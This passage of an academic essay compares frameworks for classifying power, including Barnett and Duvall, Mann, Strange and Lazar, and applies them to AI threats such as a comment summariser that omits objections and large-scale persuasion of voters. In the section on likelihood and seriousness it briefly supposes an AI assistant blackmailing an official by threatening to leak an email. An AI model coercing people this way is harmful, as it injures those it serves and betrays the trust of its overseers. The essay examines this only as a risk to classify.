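Researchers should decide what would count as harm before they see any results. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends both this and stating the possible benefits.

Statistical significance is a poor threshold for action. If the trial with 1,568 people per arm measured a change of exactly 5 points, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 points. This would show that the assistant had some effect, but not that the effect was at least 5 points. If the same trial measured no change, the interval would run from −3.5 to 3.5 points, which is good evidence against an effect of 5 points.

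The direction of a change matters as much as its size. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares changes in people's attitudes after talking to an AI system with the changes seen in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discussed the same proposals. A change that resembles the result of informed discussion is less worrying than one in the opposite direction. The agenda test could similarly compare the panels' decisions with those of a panel that had time for every item.

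| Test | Result that would justify action | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Panels leave more deserving appeals undecided with the assistant's agenda than with a clerk's | Agency managers | Reserve places for appeals on every agenda |
| Withdrawal | Former users still decide files less accurately after four weeks, and correct fewer errors or get worse job offers | Employers, unions and professional bodies | Schedule regular work without AI and require unaided exams |
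| Two assistants | Groups keep a category after the assistant stops, teach it to newcomers, and treat the same client differently | Developers and the agencies that buy from them | Change the default wording or show several descriptions |

Developers would also have to help with the tests, because they control the models' default wording and hold the usage records. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) shows that such cooperation is possible. Its researchers worked with OpenAI on a month-long experiment that assigned people to different kinds of daily conversation and measured how their preferences changed. If a developer refuses, a government that buys its products could make researcher access a condition of the contract.

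## Objections to the four-way division and the alternatives to it

A government that pays more than a million dollars for a two-assistant test of these kinds of power assumes that they are worth distinguishing. Some critics doubt that Barnett and Duvall divided power correctly. Others would classify power by what its holder controls or by who holds it.

### The line between institutional and structural power

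Political scientists have used "structural power" to mean several things. Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, found three meanings in the study of international relations: indirect control through institutions, which Barnett and Duvall call institutional power; the unintended effects of what powerful actors do; and effects that no particular actor produces. Guzzini also describes how Stephen Krasner and James Caporaso drew on the same work by Bachrach and Baratz but reached different concepts. Krasner looked for deliberate attempts to change an institution's rules, while Caporaso also counted the advantages that existing rules gave some members. If specialists disagree about what counts as structural, people who sort AI threats probably will too.

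The best reply is that institutional and structural power differ on both of the table's questions, which are whether power works through interaction or constitution and whether it is direct or diffuse. They should therefore be easier to separate than types that differ on only one, such as compulsory and institutional power. Barnett and Duvall trace much of the confusion to the word "structure". Scholars of institutional power usually use it to mean rules and procedures, whereas scholars of structural power use it to mean positions that exist only in relation to each other.

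This reply works for a single moment but not for a process that takes years. Guzzini points out that markets keep allocating people to positions, and that not everyone is or can become an employer. Rules that at first only constrain people can therefore end up creating positions. Suppose all the large employers in a region use the same screening model, and it rejects the same applicants year after year. Each rejection is a case of institutional power. After five years, these applicants may have become a separate group who can get only casual work, on terms they can't refuse. By then the power is structural, although the change was too gradual to date to a particular month.

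Someone classifying a case can record both kinds of power and give a range of dates, which shows the vagueness but doesn't remove it. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Correcting the model would help next year's applicants, but the older group would also need training and a way to bargain.

### Power that nobody holds

Guzzini would reserve the word "power" for what agents do and use "governance" for the effects of shared practices and meanings. He wants scholars to study both, but he thinks blaming individuals makes sense only for power. A regulator, for example, can fine a developer but not a category such as "low-readiness".

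He also warns against stretching one concept to cover everything. One resulting mistake is the "benefit fallacy", inferring that whoever gains from an arrangement has power over it. A free rider may profit from a system while having no power over it. The warning is useful when a sorter names the holder of power. If a new rule drives small bus operators out of business, a large rival may take over their routes, but the rival isn't the holder unless it had some influence over the rule.

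One of Barnett and Duvall's two answers to Guzzini was that he limits power to intended effects. This misreads him, because he defines an agent's power as a capacity to produce effects, whether or not the agent intends them. His example is the German central bank, which raised interest rates to control inflation after reunification. The higher rates were part of the reason speculators attacked the pound and the lira in September 1992. Guzzini counts this as German power over other countries, although the bank was dealing with a domestic problem.

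Barnett and Duvall's other, better answer is that governance always involves power, so a separate word for it suggests a division that doesn't exist. But the remaining disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. Someone who prefers Guzzini's terms could group compulsory and institutional cases under "power" and structural and productive cases under "governance", and the record would contain the same information.

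Neither vocabulary explains how to prevent a harm when nobody holds the power that causes it. Guzzini points out that even impersonal effects depend on what people do every day. The benefits agency can take "low-readiness" out of its training manual, and the charity can reprint its leaflet without the term, even if neither is to blame for the label's spread. Theories that allow only for deliberate power have to treat impersonal effects as luck, which implies that nobody can change them. Guzzini treats the ability to affect an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, and would judge the extent of responsibility case by case.

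In diplomacy, according to *The journey of power in international theory*, power conventionally brings its holders responsibility as well as rank. By analogy, the public could expect more of a developer whose wording reaches millions of people than of a single caseworker who repeats it.

### Honest persuasion on a large scale

Barnett and Duvall exclude free persuasion from power, but other scholars include it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar imagines that Alice wants Bob to reveal his firm's secrets and shows him evidence that doing so would benefit society. Lazar counts this as an exercise of power because it changes Bob's beliefs and desires. In *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin lists information among the means of influence, as when one country informs another that HIV causes AIDS.

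The exclusion matters most when an AI system talks to many people. Lazar notes that someone who can influence each voter only slightly may still have great power over an evenly divided electorate. Suppose 10 million voters are split equally between two candidates, and an assistant persuades one in 200 of one candidate's supporters to switch. That moves 25,000 votes, and the other candidate wins by 50,000. If the assistant gave every voter sound reasons, it exercised no power over any of them by Barnett and Duvall's definition, yet whoever chose which candidate it would argue for may have decided the election.

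In Barnett and Duvall's defence, a concept of power that covered all persuasion would count both a doctor who gives honest advice and a blackmailer as exercising it. Lazar can accept this because he doesn't think power is necessarily bad, and he aims to establish when it is justified. But on a list of threats, cases of honest advice would soon outnumber everything else.

The exclusion also covers less than it appears to. The voters who switched were free to disagree, but the losing candidate's remaining supporters never spoke to the assistant and still have to live under the winner. The person who directed the assistant affected them indirectly, through election rules, so there is a case for recording institutional power over them.

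Even so, auditors who check conversations one at a time would probably miss the campaign, because each conversation would look harmless. The simplest remedy is to add an entry for free persuasion, outside the four kinds of power, that records who chose the message and how many people received it. This leaves the definition unchanged and keeps a leading concern about AI in the record.

### How likely and how serious

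The label "compulsory" applies both to a chatbot's threat to leak one embarrassing email and to a military coup. Nobody could set priorities from such labels alone. Barnett and Duvall weren't trying to measure risk, so the reply to this objection is to add what the labels leave out. Baldwin, who surveys decades of work on power as a relation between actors, describes several dimensions that a sorter could record:

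- **Scope** is which parts of the affected party's behaviour the holder can influence.
- **Domain** is how many people or organisations are subject to that influence.
- **Weight** is the probability that the holder can affect them. A country with a 30% chance of getting what it wants in trade talks has less power than one with a 90% chance, other things being equal.
- **Costs** are what it takes for the holder to exert influence and for the affected party to comply.

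Lazar adds the degree of power, meaning how substantial and robust its effects on a person are. He also considers concentration, because power is more worrying when one holder has it over many people. A risk assessment also needs the probability that the situation will arise. For example, an AI system might be very unlikely to attempt blackmail even if it would almost certainly succeed.

These dimensions don't add up to a score. Baldwin points out that power has no common unit comparable to money, so any estimate of someone's overall power is likely to be controversial. Someone sorting threats can still call one worse than another if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one.

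The benefits assistant's blackmail and its queue can't be ranked in this way. The blackmail could end one official's career, while the queue might cost each of 3,000 claimants a smaller sum and is much more likely to occur. An agency that can fix only one has to make a judgement, but with separate figures it can at least see what it is trading off.

### The same threat sorted by resource

The alternatives are easiest to compare on one case, the three-page summary of 40,000 public comments that leaves out the objection from twelve small bus operators whose routes the draft rule would make illegal.

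In the four-way division, this is institutional power, which the agency may share with the developer of the language model that wrote the summary. Structural power would develop if officials lost the ability to assess comments themselves. The case would also involve productive power if the summary's groupings, such as "industry" and "activists", became the normal way to think about the public.

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Ideological power comes from control over meanings, norms and rituals; economic power from control over production and exchange; military power from organised violence; and political power from the state's central regulation of its territory. Whoever controls the summary gains political power, because the agency uses the summary to write a binding rule, and some ideological power, because the summary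 shapes what officials believe the public wants.

Mann also explained that people so often comply with those who have power over them because the powerful have an organisation and they have none of their own through which to resist. Each bus operator sent one letter and may not know that eleven others raised the same point. A national trade association would have been more likely to notice the omission and complain. Mann's division shows more clearly than the others what the affected people would need to fight back.

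An older list of this type, by the historian E. H. Carr, separates military, economic and propaganda power. Barnett and Duvall treat these as refinements of compulsory power because one actor can use each of them to control another directly. That answer fits Mann's list less well, since his ideological power includes norms that spread without anyone giving orders.

Susan Strange divided structural power among the structures of security, finance, production and knowledge. Someone classifying threats by these structures would look beyond the agency to whoever supplies its knowledge. If 30 agencies in several countries use the same summariser, its developer influences what all of them learn about public opinion, and one update can change the rules each agency makes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, which applies Strange's theory to AI, warns that countries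 away from the frontier of development, such as Spain and Chile, may adopt AI widely without controlling the finance, infrastructure and technology behind it.

Control of this kind doesn't by itself explain a particular result. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, complains that "The US won because of its structural power" often only appears to explain why the US won. Saying that the bus operators lost because the developer dominates the knowledge structure would be just as empty. To explain their loss, an investigator would have to show that the agency would have seen their objection if it had used a different summariser or none.

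### The same threat sorted by type of influence

Lazar distinguishes three ways to exercise power over people: by affecting their interests, their options, or their beliefs and desires. In this case, the summary changes what the official believes, the rule then removes the operators' option to run their routes, and their income falls, which harms their interests. Separating these effects shows how the influence passes from one person to the next, which a single label for the whole case does not.

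Lazar also says that the AI system itself very likely holds the power if it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise and isn't under another agent's effective control. A summariser that follows the agency's template is only a tool, but one that has learned for itself which comments matter, and reads them far faster than staff can check, might hold the power itself.

Lazar sets aside the power of social structures. He argues that other concepts can describe how these structures distribute advantages, but adds that any full theory of power must take them into account. Someone who used only his three categories could miss officials gradually losing the skill to read comments.

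Srivastava and Bullock would distinguish three kinds of power in the agency's use of the summariser. The agency gains instrumental power if it can finish rules faster. It gains structural power, in their sense, if building the system into its procedures weakens the position of those who comment. Discursive power, the most revealing of the three in this case, includes shaping what citizens think they are entitled to. If agencies present a machine summary as proper consideration, people may stop expecting an official to read their objections, and agencies would then face less pressure to have an official do so. Srivastava and Bullock warn that such effects are harder to observe than lobbying money or market share.

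### The same threat sorted by actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems now function as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They describe five forms of power that pass between these actors: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. In the ordinary sense of these words, the summariser has epistemic power over the official, because it affects what the official knows, and narrative power, because it produces the account of what the public said. The state keeps the authoritative power to issue the rule.

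This approach exposes a gap in the law. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that agencies increasingly rely on AI to develop and carry out policy, while legal standards for delegating decisions and giving reasons still assume human officials. A court can ask why an official rejected an objection, but the official here never saw it. If the system is called an actor, the agency could blame it for the omission. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their claim describes how AI systems function and doesn't make the systems persons, so it gives the agency no excuse.

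Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, also start from the idea that AI has changed power itself. They propose a fourth face of power, "pre-emptive power", in which AI systems predict and shape what happens before anyone makes a visible decision. Their examples include the way dashboards and queues are ordered.

This probably doesn't need a category of its own. Keeping an objection from an official is control of the agenda, whether a clerk or a model does it, and Baldwin argues that even the earlier faces didn't require a fundamentally new concept of power. But Tumin and Edelmann offer practical questions for finding those responsible: who set the system's objectives, who chose the data, who decided when it should raise an alert, who designed the means of overriding it and who answers for its mistakes. For the summariser, the answers could be five different people at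 the agency and the developer.

### Which division to use

| Division | The comment summariser | What it is best at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Duvall's four kinds | Institutional, perhaps later structural or productive | Whether people are only constrained or have changed | How likely and how serious the harm is |
| Mann's four sources | Political and ideological | What people would need in order to resist | How the omission happened |
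| Strange's four structures | Knowledge | Control that many agencies depend on | What happened in one office |
| Lazar's three ways | Beliefs, then options and interests | Each step of the influence, and whether the AI system is the holder | Slow loss of skill |
| Srivastava and Bullock's three types | Instrumental, structural and discursive | Lower expectations among citizens | The line between rules and positions |
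| The four actors of *The Digital Gorilla* | AI acting between people and the state | Gaps in legal accountability | Differences among people at the same agency |

Which division to use depends on the question. Someone who asks what to guard should sort by resource, using Mann's or Strange's list. At the agency, this would lead to the archive of comments, the instructions given to the model and the contract with its developer. Someone who asks how influence works should sort by relation, using Barnett and Duvall's four kinds as the main division and Lazar's three ways for the individual steps. A court or parliament that asks who is responsible should sort by actor and then put Tumin and Edelmann's questions to the people involved.

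When all three questions matter, starting with how the influence works makes sense. Baldwin compares a list of resources to a hand of cards, which nobody can judge without knowing whether the game is poker or bridge. Likewise, the agency can't tell what to guard until it knows where the operators' objection disappeared. If the model left it out, the agency should examine the model's instructions and the developer's default settings. But if the objection was on page two and the official ignored it, a better summariser wouldn't help.
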